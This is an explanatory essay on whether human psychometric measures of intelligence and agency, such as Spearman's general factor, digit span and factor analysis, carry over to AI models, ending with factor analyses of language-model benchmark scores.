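# Whether human measures of intelligence and agency apply to AI systems

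## What human measures of intelligence and agency measure

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental qualities, such as intelligence and personality, by scoring people on tests and questionnaires. Its best-known instrument is the intelligence test. Its best-established finding is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on other kinds too, a pattern psychologists summarize as a general factor. Some researchers now give AI models the tests that psychologists wrote for people. Others use only the statistical methods, collecting the scores of many models on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models) and looking for a similar general factor. A related proposal is to try any new AI measure of agency, roughly the capacity to pursue goals through one's own choices, on people first and see whether it ranks them in line with independent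 evidence of how agentic they are.

The main objection to applying human measures to AI systems is that these systems learn and work under different limits from people. Abilities that occur together in people may therefore occur separately in machines, and a quick test that is a good indicator of a wider ability in people may indicate little about a machine. Judging this objection requires knowing what the measures pick up in people, which is less obvious than it seems.

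### Spearman's schoolchildren and the general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, examined how strongly different abilities correlate in children. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested how finely the twenty-four oldest pupils could distinguish tones, shades of grey and weights. The school ranked the same pupils for cleverness, and the two oldest ranked their schoolmates for common sense. At a preparatory school, he tested thirty-three boys on pitch and used their examination rankings in four subjects, adjusted for age.

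His tool was the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Take each child's distance from the middle of the group on one measure, x, and on another measure, y. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

If the children far above the middle on one measure are also far above it on the other, the products xy come out positive and r approaches 1. If standing on one measure is no guide to standing on the other, positive and negative products cancel and r falls near 0. The preparatory school gave Spearman these correlations:

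| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek also tended to be good at hearing that one note was slightly sharper than another. The pitch figures come from the twenty-two boys who took music lessons. Including the other eleven somewhat weakens the correlation between pitch and each school subject, but the subjects keep the same order. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for the pattern in which scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively across a population. The psychologist A. R. Jensen's encyclopedia entry *General Intelligence Factor* treats this pattern as the basic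 fact and the general factor as merely a consequence of it. The pattern is a tendency, so individuals can be exceptions. Spearman remarked that the best musician in his school was far from standing high intellectually.

Spearman's explanation was that dissimilar mental tasks correlate because each draws, to its own degree, on one common function. He labelled it g, and it now goes by the name of the general intelligence factor. The method that he began, factor analysis, explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved dimensions, the factors. In its simplest form each person's score on test i, put on a standard scale, is

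score on test i = λᵢ × g + something specific to test i

where λᵢ is the test's loading, meaning how strongly the test depends on g. If nothing except g links the tests, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 would give 0.63, which happens to be the figure in the table for classics and music.

A single general factor, g, does not account for everything that tests have in common. Spearman already saw this when he compared closely similar tests. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises did not fully share, and he put that portion at 26%. Jensen describes how later psychologists added "group factors", such as a verbal or a spatial factor, which belong to some tests and not others. For some years, the method of Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, replaced g with a set of separate "primary" abilities.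 Thurstone himself then pointed out that these abilities correlate, and that a second factor analysis of those correlations brings g back. Whether a general factor appears can therefore depend on how the analyst sets up the calculation, and this also matters when interpreting reports that AI models have or lack one.

### What the percentage means

Claims about a general factor, or g, usually come with a percentage. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts g's typical share at 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, where variance is a measure of how much scores differ. A small calculation shows why this percentage doesn't measure how unified minds are.

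Analysts often estimate g by the first principal component: the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences among the people tested. Put k tests on a common scale, so that each has a variance of 1 and the whole battery has a variance of k. Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r. The best weights are then equal, and the component has a variance of 1 + (k−1)r: the 1 is what any single test brings, and each of the other k−1 tests adds r. Its share of the whole is

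(1 + (k−1)r) / k

The share of variance that the first component explains is nearly impossible to interpret without the number of tests, because it depends on that number as well as on how strongly the tests correlate. Four tests that correlate at 0.3 give (1 + 0.9)/4, or 47.5%, while five tests that correlate at 0.82 give (1 + 3.28)/5, or about 86%. If the correlation stays at 0.3 but the battery grows from four tests to twenty, the share drops from 47.5% to 33.5%. Four tests with no correlation still give 25%, because a component can always account for one test's worth of variance.

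The choice of tests matters as well as the number, because a battery of near-duplicates will always produce a large general factor. Spearman's fifteen correlations among six measures average 0.61, which the formula converts to a general factor accounting for about 68% of the variance. Using only the four school subjects, without pitch and music, raises the average to 0.715 and the share to about 79% for the same boys.

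The result also depends on the method. The first component includes some of the variance specific to each test, whereas a factor in the strict sense includes only the variance the tests share. When every pair of tests correlates at r, the factor's share of the variance is r. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) used scores from a large British health study on four tests: matrix puzzles, matching symbols to digits, verbal and numerical reasoning, and joining numbers and letters in alternating order. Before correction for age and sex, the first component accounted for 55% of the variance and the general factor for 40%. This is the gap expected for four tests with an average correlation of 0.4. The figure in the paper's abstract is lower still, at one third.

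Age probably contributed to that last drop, since the participants ranged from 44 to 81 and older people tend to do worse on several of these tests. The make-up of a group can greatly raise or lower a correlation. Among children aged five to fifteen, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and sprinting will correlate strongly because older children do better at each. Among thirty-six younger children at the village school, Spearman found a correlation of −0.25 between hearing and intelligence. Age had affected the two measures in opposite directions, and after corrections for age and measurement error the correlation became +0.41. He thought the series too rough to prove anything else.

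Even so, g does not depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, when a large sample of people takes two different batteries, each of them diverse, the two g factors correlate highly, so people rank in much the same order on both. For people, the ranking is therefore more stable than the percentage, which changes with the battery. AI models would have to be tested to find out whether their ranking is also stable across batteries.

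### A population and an individual

g is a fact about how people differ from one another. If everyone alive had exactly the same broad set of abilities, no test score would vary, no correlation would exist, and factor analysis would find no g, though every one of those people could read, reckon and plan. A large g likewise gives no assurance that any given person is good at many things. It means that someone who beats the average on one test will probably beat it on the next.

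Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, make this point with AI in mind and propose a separate measure of breadth that needs only one individual. They imagine two agents with the same average score, 0.625, on six tasks. The first gets something on every task, and the second fails two tasks completely. When the questions are sorted by difficulty, the second agent looks more general, although the first looks more general from its even task scores. The second reliably solves the easy questions and fails on hard ones, while the first gets every question in one subject area wrong, including the easy ones.

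Some researchers plot an agent's success rate, ψ, against the difficulty of the questions, h. Capability is the area under the curve, ∫ψ(h)dh. Generality is high when the curve falls steeply, so that the agent solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and nearly nothing beyond it. One agent can be more general than another without being more capable. On 25 problems that asked for the next letter in a series, one human subject had more generality but less capability than a computer program. On a different set of tasks, some simple learning programs were more general than people at about the same capability. This doesn't show that those programs have broader minds than people, because the result covers only the tasks in the set and depends on how the researcher scores difficulty. It does establish that how general a system is and whether there is a g among these systems are separate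 questions.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty, which is that AI systems have no natural population. Psychologists can draw a representative sample of British adults, but nobody can say what a representative sample of AI models would be, or whether five versions of one company's model should count as five individuals or one. The choice of sample matters even with people. Spearman knew of weaker correlations among students at Columbia University but gave them little weight, because he thought a university was the wrong place to look. He argued that students specialise in the studies that serve their purposes, which weakens the natural links between abilities. The same reasoning would apply to AI models, since developers also choose what to train them for.

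### When the same score means the same thing

A test score is evidence about what psychologists call a construct, an unobserved quality, such as reasoning, that the test is meant to measure. Spearman used a shooting experiment to show how to reason about a quantity from imperfect measurements. A man fired at numbered bands on a target in a set order, then repeated the series. A woman did the same with her own series. Each list of hits was an imperfect record of the numbers aimed at. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, while his two rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. Correcting for these errors gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36) = 1.00, which correctly indicates that the man and woman had aimed at the same series. Anyone could check that result against the numbers aimed at, but reasoning and agency can't be observed directly, so conclusions about them depend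 heavily on the assumed link between score and construct.

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Spearman found that, after he corrected for measurement error, the ability to tell two close tones apart correlated at 0.94 with general intelligence. He suggested that a few minutes with a monochord (a one-stringed instrument) indicated a child's brightness almost as well as rank in the arithmetic class. Modern psychologists would put the correlation much lower. Even if his figure were right, the test would not measure intelligence in a machine. The typical boy with music lessons could separate tones about 2.3 vibrations per second apart, and an electronic guitar tuner does better than that without being intelligent. The test relied on a link between hearing and general ability in boys that does not exist in the tuner.

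The link was already weaker in another group, pupils with little musical practice, where the corrected correlation was 0.72. Spearman warned that he had not determined the errors precisely for this group. A correlation of 0.94 means that general intelligence accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variance in pitch discrimination, and one of 0.72 means about half.

Measurement invariance is the condition that rules out such surprises. A test has it across two populations if it relates to its construct in the same way in both. A simple model makes this exact:

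score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the score that someone with zero ability would get. The loading means the same as before, but is now in points per unit of ability. If we leave error aside, people might score 10 + 2 × ability on some test while AI models score 30 + 2 × ability. The extra 20 points might come from having met similar questions in training. A model with an ability of 5 would then score 30 + 10 = 40, and a person with three times that ability would get the same score, 10 + 30 = 40.

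In this example, the test ranks people correctly and ranks models correctly, so nothing looks wrong within either group. A researcher who validated it on people and then on models would get excellent results both times, but would still go wrong when comparing a model with a person. Equal loadings, which psychometricians call metric invariance, make differences comparable, so a ten-point gap means the same in both groups. Comparing levels requires equal intercepts as well, a condition called scalar invariance.

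Unequal loadings cause a different problem. If the loading is 2 for people and 4 for models, a 20-point gap in scores represents 10 units of ability among people but only 5 among models. If the loading for models is zero, the test does not measure their ability at all, however well it works on people. A zero loading is the main concern with a proxy, and trials on people cannot detect it because they can only estimate the loading for people.

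Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note a version of the problem in item response theory, the standard modern method for estimating ability and question difficulty together from patterns of right and wrong answers. The estimates are relative to the population that gave the answers, so they cannot properly be compared with estimates from another population, even when both took the same set of tests.

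*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* separates two readings of g. On the "reflective" reading, g is a real attribute of people that causes their scores. On the "formative" reading, g is a consequence of the scores, much as a price index summarises prices without setting them. A researcher who extracts a general factor from AI benchmark scores has found a summary of those scores. Showing that this factor is the same attribute as g in people would take much more, and the claim is hard even to state precisely because there is still no accepted account of what g is in people.

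### Agency has no such battery

There is at least broad agreement on what an intelligence test looks like, but "agency" names several different things, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

In personality psychology, agency is the trait of being assertive, ambitious and inclined to take charge of one's life. Psychologists mostly measure it by asking people to describe themselves. Decision theorists and economists tend to look for consistent choice. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water, and the more often a chooser breaks rules like this, the harder it is to say that the choices serve a stable goal. Agency can also mean pursuing goals over a long period, making plans and repairing them when they fail. Another meaning is independence from instruction, which is how much an agent does, and perhaps how far it chooses its own goals,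 without being told.

A soldier who carries out a hard order over many weeks pursues a goal persistently but with little independence. A person may choose among the dishes on a menu with perfect consistency and never initiate anything. An AI system that works for hours on a programming task is more like the soldier than the ambitious person described in personality questionnaires, and calling all of them "agentic" obscures these differences.

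In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, both at the University of Michigan, decline to look for a single correct definition of agency. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations about the value of possible actions, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from feedback, and doing all this with some autonomy. Each capacity comes in degrees, so each agent has a profile across the seven, and Chai and Railton doubt that the higher forms of agency fit on any single scale. At the low end they place the larva of a sponge, which can swim towards light and find a spot to settle but cannot plan, and the robotic vacuum cleaner, which can learn the map of a room. Present AI agents have fuller profiles, but people still specify most of their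 goals. The system's freedom lies in choosing sub-goals and carrying out plans, as when a passenger names the destination and a driverless car works out the route.

If that is right, a single agency score will always involve a decision about how to weigh one capacity against another. Intelligence testers face the same decision, but it matters much less for them because scores on all the tests correlate positively (the "positive manifold"), so different weights give similar rankings. Persistence, consistency and independence may or may not correlate in people, and even if they do, that would not show that they correlate in machines.

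Agency is also harder to score. Jensen confines g to behaviour that can be assessed against an objective standard of performance, such as the right answer to a matrix puzzle. But a person who gives up on a goal may lack persistence or may have good reason to stop, and refusing an instruction can show independence or a failure to understand it. An hour-long test can also include plenty of puzzles but shows very little about whether someone keeps a purpose for a year. Chai and Railton call for a science of AI evaluation that uses several measures to cover several dimensions, and they list combining those measures into an overall verdict as an unsolved problem. So researchers cannot adapt an established human battery to measure AI agency in the way they can to measure AI reasoning. They have to build a test and then find evidence that it works, and people are the obvious subjects to try it on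 because there is other evidence about how agentic they are.

Applying a human measure to AI, or making measures for AI the way we make them for people, raises two questions. If a measure sorts people sensibly, how much does that support using it on AI systems? And since people and machines have different constraints on lifetime, memory, computing power and communication, do those differences break the link between score and construct that the measure depends on?

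## Why different constraints could break a human measure

The argument against carrying a human test over to machines is short enough to write out in steps:

1. A quick test works as a proxy for a wider ability in some group only if something links the two in that group.
2. In people, the link may depend on limits that all people have, such as a short life and a single brain.
3. AI systems lack some of those limits and have others of their own.
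4. So the link may be missing in AI systems, and a test that is a good proxy in people may be a poor one in machines.

Most of the doubt concerns the claim about people. A limit can link two abilities if it is tighter for some people than for others. Everyone can hold only a little in mind at once, but those who can hold more will tend to do better on any test that relies on this capacity. A limit that was identical in everyone couldn't make scores correlate, but it could still help make a test a good proxy by ruling out other ways to score well. No law student can memorise every legal question and answer ever published, so a student who passes the bar exam has probably learned some law.

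### Time, computation and communication

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) tries to derive the typical features of human thought from the problems that human minds have to solve. He thinks those problems share three features. People have limited time to learn, limited computation, and no direct way to copy what is in one brain into another.

Griffiths argues that people learn fast because their time is limited. A person gets well under a million hours of experience in a lifetime, and has to learn some things much sooner. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them. Lifespan also affects how long it is worth exploring the world before settling down to use what one knows, which may help to explain childhood. A learner with little data has to rely on inductive bias, the machine-learning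 term for whatever influences a learner's conclusions other than the data. Griffiths suggests that evolution gave people good biases, much as a developer might train a system on a large data set before giving it a small one.

AI developers can often get more data instead. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take more than 5,000 years to say at 150 words a minute without stopping.

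Limited computation produces the habit of breaking problems into parts and reusing old solutions. Griffiths describes the trade-off with a formula from AI research. A thinker should choose the computation c that gives the largest value of

expected value of the action that c leads to − cost(c)

When computation is nearly unlimited, a system can plan all the way to the final goal without subgoals. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube, which a computer with a gigantic lookup table can solve from any position in at most 20 moves. The fastest human solvers take around 50, using memorised sequences and intermediate goals such as completing one side, but their whole method fits in a short booklet. Go experts have likewise found some computer moves alien because they couldn't see what goal a move served.

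Griffiths traces language, teaching and the build-up of culture over generations to limited communication. This limit also makes the others worse, because people cannot simply combine their lifetimes of experience or the computing power of their brains. Machines can pass data directly to one another, so if one copy of a program is destroyed, the other copies can still benefit from its experience.

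Griffiths concludes that AI systems without these limits may lack traits we associate with human intelligence and still be intelligent. He allows that some machines will face similar limits. A space probe has little power and a slow radio link, and it has to make its own decisions, so he would expect it to think somewhat like us.

This account doesn't by itself support the argument about tests, because Griffiths explains what nearly all people have in common, whereas the general factor, g, concerns how they differ. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, warn that psychologists often make mistakes when they move between these two kinds of question. A perfect explanation of how people do arithmetic might not help explain why some do it better. Having one brain and one lifetime can explain why nobody can use certain shortcuts,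 but to explain a correlation, Griffiths's account needs the further claim that these limits constrain some people more than others.

His examples also come from game-playing programs and early language models. AI agents now do choose subgoals, as Chai and Railton describe. Perhaps subgoals still save enough computation to be worthwhile, or perhaps the agents learned the habit from human writing.

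### Repeating digits

The limits of working memory vary between people. Psychologists can test them by reading out a string of digits and asking the person to repeat it, either in the same order or backwards. According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, David Wechsler added memory span to his intelligence test because it correlated positively with the other parts.

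*Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests* reports moderate correlations between scores on a reasoning test and digit span: 0.37 when people repeated the digits forwards, 0.43 when they repeated them backwards, and 0.46 when they put them in order. *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention* (Cochrane, Simmering and Green, 2019) describes a group of theories that explain such links by limits on processing capacity that affect many kinds of task.

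Suppose a shared capacity limit is the only thing connecting forward digit span to reasoning, and each has a loading of 0.6 on it. That gives a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, about what the study found. If a system has no such limit on digit span, the loading for digit span falls to zero and the correlation becomes 0 × 0.6 = 0, however well the system reasons.

A language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, may hold many thousands of digits, which remain available while the model writes its answer. The model can repeat them by copying, as a text editor can. This is an inference from how the models work, and a model may still make mistakes in a very long string. A developer can lengthen the window without making the model better at reasoning. The usual forward digit span test stops at nine digits, so nearly all current models should get full marks, and a test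 on which everyone gets full marks can't correlate with any other measure.

Backward digit span may be no better than forward digit span as a measure of AI models. In people, its loading on intelligence is almost twice as high, usually explained by the need to store the digits and rearrange them at the same time. A model that still has the digits in its context has much less to store.

Digit span is easy to break, though, because it measures the memory limit itself and so fails for a system without that limit. A test made of new reasoning problems is less vulnerable, because to pass it, a system has to do some of what the test is meant to measure.

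### What g could be, and what follows for machines

How far the problem extends beyond digit span depends on why cognitive tests correlate in people. Psychologists have at least four explanations, but they devised them for human minds, so any conclusions about machines are inferences.

The oldest explanation of the general factor, g, is that people differ in one underlying capacity that every test draws on. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists several candidates, including processing speed, working memory, control of attention and the functioning of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. If the capacity depends on mitochondria, no machine has g, whatever correlations its scores show. Machines do have processing speed, but it plays a different role in them, since a faster chip will usually get the same answers from the same model, only sooner. On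 this explanation, models would show a comparable general factor only if they also differed in a single resource that limits their performance on everything. According to van der Maas and colleagues, the main objection to the theory is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the capacity is.

Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, proposed in 1916 that no such capacity is needed. In his account, each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If two tests each use 40 independent and equally important processes and share 20 of them, their scores will correlate at 20/40, or 0.5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists how easily such overlap produces a general factor as one of the standing criticisms of g.

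On Thomson's view, the correlation between two tests depends on how much the processes used to solve them overlap, and this overlap may differ between machines and people. A person who solves two similar puzzles probably uses the same steps for both, but a model might remember the answer to one from its training data and have to work out the other. It would then use mostly different processes for the two puzzles. Even two benchmarks that share only long written instructions would correlate if some models read instructions better than others.

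The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load heavily on g, and that forward and backward digit span correlate only modestly with each other even though the two tests are very similar. Van der Maas and colleagues are unsure how robust these findings are.

Van der Maas and colleagues favour a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. They borrow their equation from the ecology of species that benefit each other. With only two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the growth of the first is

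dx₁/dt = a x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a c x₁x₂/K₁

Here a is the speed of growth, K₁ is the level that the ability would reach alone, and c is the amount of help it gets from the other ability. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + c x₂ and, by the same reasoning, x₂ = K₂ + c x₁. Now suppose that K₁ and K₂ vary equally from person to person and are uncorrelated, so that no common cause exists. Solving the two equations gives a correlation between the full-grown abilities of

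r = 2c / (1 + c²)

When c is zero, r is zero. When c is 0.2, r is about 0.38, so even weak help is enough to produce a correlation about as large as the one between digit span and reasoning.

Some direct evidence for this comes from people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model with a single general factor (g). The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that g is stable from the age of three, when the abilities would have had little time to strengthen each other. Two defenders of mutualism have replied that his main premise is wrong.

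If mutualism is right, correlations among a model's abilities depend on whether learning one thing during training helps it learn another. These correlations should grow as training goes on and weaken when a developer improves one ability separately, for example by adding a tool or practice problems for a single benchmark.

Process overlap theory, the fourth explanation, revises Thomson's. In this theory, tests draw on some domain-specific processes, such as spatial ones, and on several general processes of executive attention, including keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. No single process is necessary for every test, but many tests need some of the attention processes, so attention acts as a bottleneck. Strength in one domain cannot make up for failure in another. If someone has a 0.9 chance of managing the spatial part of a puzzle and a 0.5 chance of managing the attention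 part, the chance of solving it is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and perfect spatial ability would raise that only to 0.5.

Machines could have a different bottleneck from people, such as reading images or keeping track of a long task. A battery of tests that strained that ability would produce a general factor among machines, but the factor would reflect their own bottleneck. Adding a test that didn't strain it would weaken the factor, even if the test was an excellent measure of g in people.

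So a positive manifold among AI models would not by itself show which of these explanations applied. Statistics can't always distinguish them even in people. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply the same covariances among the scores.

This matters for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. In *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, Serpico and Frixione (2018) distinguish g as a statistical summary of test scores from g as a mechanism in the brain. The summary rests on a stable finding, but many neuroscientists doubt that the mechanism exists. Serpico and Frixione therefore doubt that g can guide engineers who want to copy how human minds work, but think it might help in judging whether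 a machine behaves as intelligently as a person.

Their second conclusion is too generous. An IQ score is a useful summary of a person because it correlates with other abilities in humans. If that correlation doesn't hold for machines, a machine's score summarises only its performance on the test, even for someone who cares only about behaviour.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) is more critical of what it describes as importing g into AI. It argues that the old criticisms of factor analysis also apply to machines, and that choosing tests involves human judgements about which abilities matter. It also criticises the 2021 paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues for taking the explanatory role of g in people for granted. That criticism is only partly fair, because the 2021 paper's measure of generality works for a single system and doesn't need g.

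### Strange and jagged intelligence

Some philosophers doubt that minds can be ranked on a single scale at all, whatever test is used. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them.

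The weights in an overall score can decide which system ranks first. Suppose one system scores 90 for reasoning and 30 for memory, and another scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, the second system wins by 65 to 60. If reasoning counts for 70% of the total, the first wins by 72 to 63. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that for any overall score, another equally plausible score will give a very different result.

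They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make. Solving IQ-style puzzles correlates at best with one type of cognitive capacity "in one species", so a machine's high IQ score is no evidence that it has a broadly humanlike set of abilities. They argue that a strange error is likewise no proof that a machine lacks general intelligence. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, but people have blind spots too, and nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

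The argument about weights is weaker when abilities correlate strongly, as they do on intelligence tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel partly concede this when they write that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that human skills are largely separate, which is hard to reconcile with a century of positive correlations between cognitive tests. Researchers can measure whether the correlations are weak among AI models.

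Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a more empirical case in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She writes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, but that this does not hold for AI. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't affect the total. All the models they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. Those results are from 2025 or earlier, and developers have released many better models since, though Mitchell thinks puzzling failures have persisted.

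She also gives a reason why human exams may mislead. Their designers tacitly assumed that nobody taking the exam had memorised large parts of the internet. A language model may be able to take this shortcut, which was closed to the law student. GPT-4, for instance, did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapted established human test batteries to score AI systems in ten areas, including reasoning and memory, and found a similarly uneven profile, which it called "jagged".

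But a population of models can have jagged profiles by human standards and still have a strong general factor, because factor analysis ignores the average score on each test. Suppose that three models score 90, 80 and 70 in mathematics and 30, 20 and 10 on visual puzzles. All three are far better at mathematics, yet the two sets of scores correlate perfectly. Mathematics scores would then predict very well which model is better at visual puzzles, but anyone who used human norms to estimate a model's puzzle score from its mathematics score would badly overestimate it. Mitchell's kiwi example is more damaging, because the same model succeeds and fails on nearly the same problem.

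### Replies to the argument

Language models learn from people, so they might acquire human patterns of ability without human limits. Mitchell explains that a model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Human workers then compare its answers, and their preferences guide further training. People wrote most of the text, and they explain things in steps, set subgoals and teach.

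An AI system can come to resemble humans in some ways without learning from human examples. *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?* (van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson, 2021) discusses the "cognitive wheel", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of an invention that works well but that nature doesn't use. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was one, since it examined 200 million positions a second. Leela Chess Zero, which is designed to learn from games against itself, has won praise for playing more like a human.

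This reply works better for habits of thought than for correlations. If good lawyers tend to be good at mathematics, that is a pattern in which people have which skills. A model that learns from legal briefs and mathematical proofs can pick up both skills, whether or not the same people could have written both. Correlations among models come from how models differ, and nearly all of them learn from human writing.

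Models do differ in size and in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Larger models with more training tend to be better at many things at once, so scale could link abilities in machines even if machines have no counterpart to anything in human biology. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reported a general factor stronger than is typical in people, and plotted models' scores on that factor against their number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

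I think scale is the best reply to the claim that the link is missing, but it replaces the human link with a different one. Scale may affect models' scores much as age affects schoolchildren's. A test could then separate small models from large ones very well but distinguish poorly between two models of the same size. Scale also wouldn't provide a link for digit span if developers set the length of the context window separately.

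The argument also has a logical gap, because different constraints make it possible for a measure to fail but don't show that it does. A bathroom scale made for people weighs a sack of potatoes correctly, because none of the differences between people and potatoes affects how the scale works. A critic of a particular test should therefore be able to name the difference that makes it fail, as one can for digit span. But while we know how a scale's reading depends on weight, psychologists still disagree about what causes the correlations between test scores that g summarizes, so nobody can be sure that none of the differences between people and machines matters. The sensible default is to treat a test's success in people as a reason to try it on machines, and to withhold judgement until someone has.

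### Evidence for and against

A human measure would pass a demanding test if it predicted how well models do on other, varied tasks that their developers had not trained them for. The models should come from different developers and be similar in size and training compute, so that scale alone can't explain the result. If the measure predicted wider performance about as well among these models as it does among people, its link to the wider ability would have held under different constraints, and the argument would fail for that measure.

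The argument that different constraints could break a human measure would gain support if test scores correlated reliably with other abilities in people but hardly at all across models, provided the models' scores varied enough for a correlation to show. It would also gain support if a change such as lengthening the context window or training on old exam questions raised a model's test score without affecting its other abilities. If training on the test improved performance on a wide range of new tasks, that would be evidence against the argument.

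High scores alone don't show whether human measures apply to AI systems, since both sides expect machines to do well on some human tests. Odd mistakes are weak evidence unless they show that a model's success on one problem doesn't predict its success on nearly identical ones.

The claim that people's limits link their abilities is harder to test, because nobody can remove those limits from a person. Researchers could instead impose limits on machines. They could train many small models with different memory capacities, force them to reason within that memory, and see whether the models with longer digit spans also reason better. If they did, and the correlation disappeared once every model had ample memory, a shared limit would be enough to create the link. If the correlation stayed just as strong with ample memory, something other than the limit would have to explain it.

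## Factor analysis of language-model benchmark scores

Factor analysis needs a table of scores with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test, and the test-takers need not be people. AI leaderboards publish such tables for hundreds or thousands of models. Since 2023, several researchers have applied factor analysis to them. Most found a dominant general factor, but they disagree about how many other factors there are and what the general one represents.

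### From a leaderboard to a factor

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and other developers, and ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. The tasks included summarising news articles, solving school mathematics problems and judging whether film reviews were positive.

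The first step is to correlate every pair of columns. The 27 tasks form 351 pairs, and their correlations averaged 0.56. Two sets of mathematics problems correlated at 0.96, while school mathematics and film reviews correlated at only 0.12. Most of the correlations were positive, so the models showed a positive manifold, though the correlations varied more than those for Spearman's schoolboys.

Next, the analyst must decide how many factors to keep. The calculation extracts factors one at a time, each explaining as much as possible of the remaining variation in scores, and the later ones usually reflect noise. A common rule, parallel analysis, repeats the calculation on a same-sized table of random numbers and keeps only the factors that explain more than their random counterparts. Burnell and colleagues got three factors using a different rule, the Hull method, which identifies the point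 where an extra factor no longer improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

The analyst then rotates the factors, which changes how they divide up the variance without changing how well they fit. Suppose two reasoning tests load 0.7 on a first factor and 0.4 on a second, while two language tests load 0.7 and −0.4. The first factor explains 49% of the variance and the second 16%. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the reasoning tests loadings of about 0.78 and 0.21, and the language tests 0.21 and 0.78, so each factor now explains 32.5%. Both versions imply correlations of 0.65 between tests of the same kind and 0.33 between tests of different kinds. But the unrotated factors look like a general factor and a minor contrast between reasoning and language, while the rotated factors look like two separate abilities.

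After rotation, Burnell and colleagues' three factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. The researchers named the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of ordinary text) and reasoning, based on which tasks loaded on each. The names fit the tasks loosely. For example, a test of social bias and a test of resisting popular falsehoods had the highest loadings on "reasoning", while two tasks that require deduction loaded only 0.40 and 0.28. Burnell and colleagues suggest that working out an answer on the spot helps with the bias and falsehood tests, but they accept that naming factors is partly subjective.

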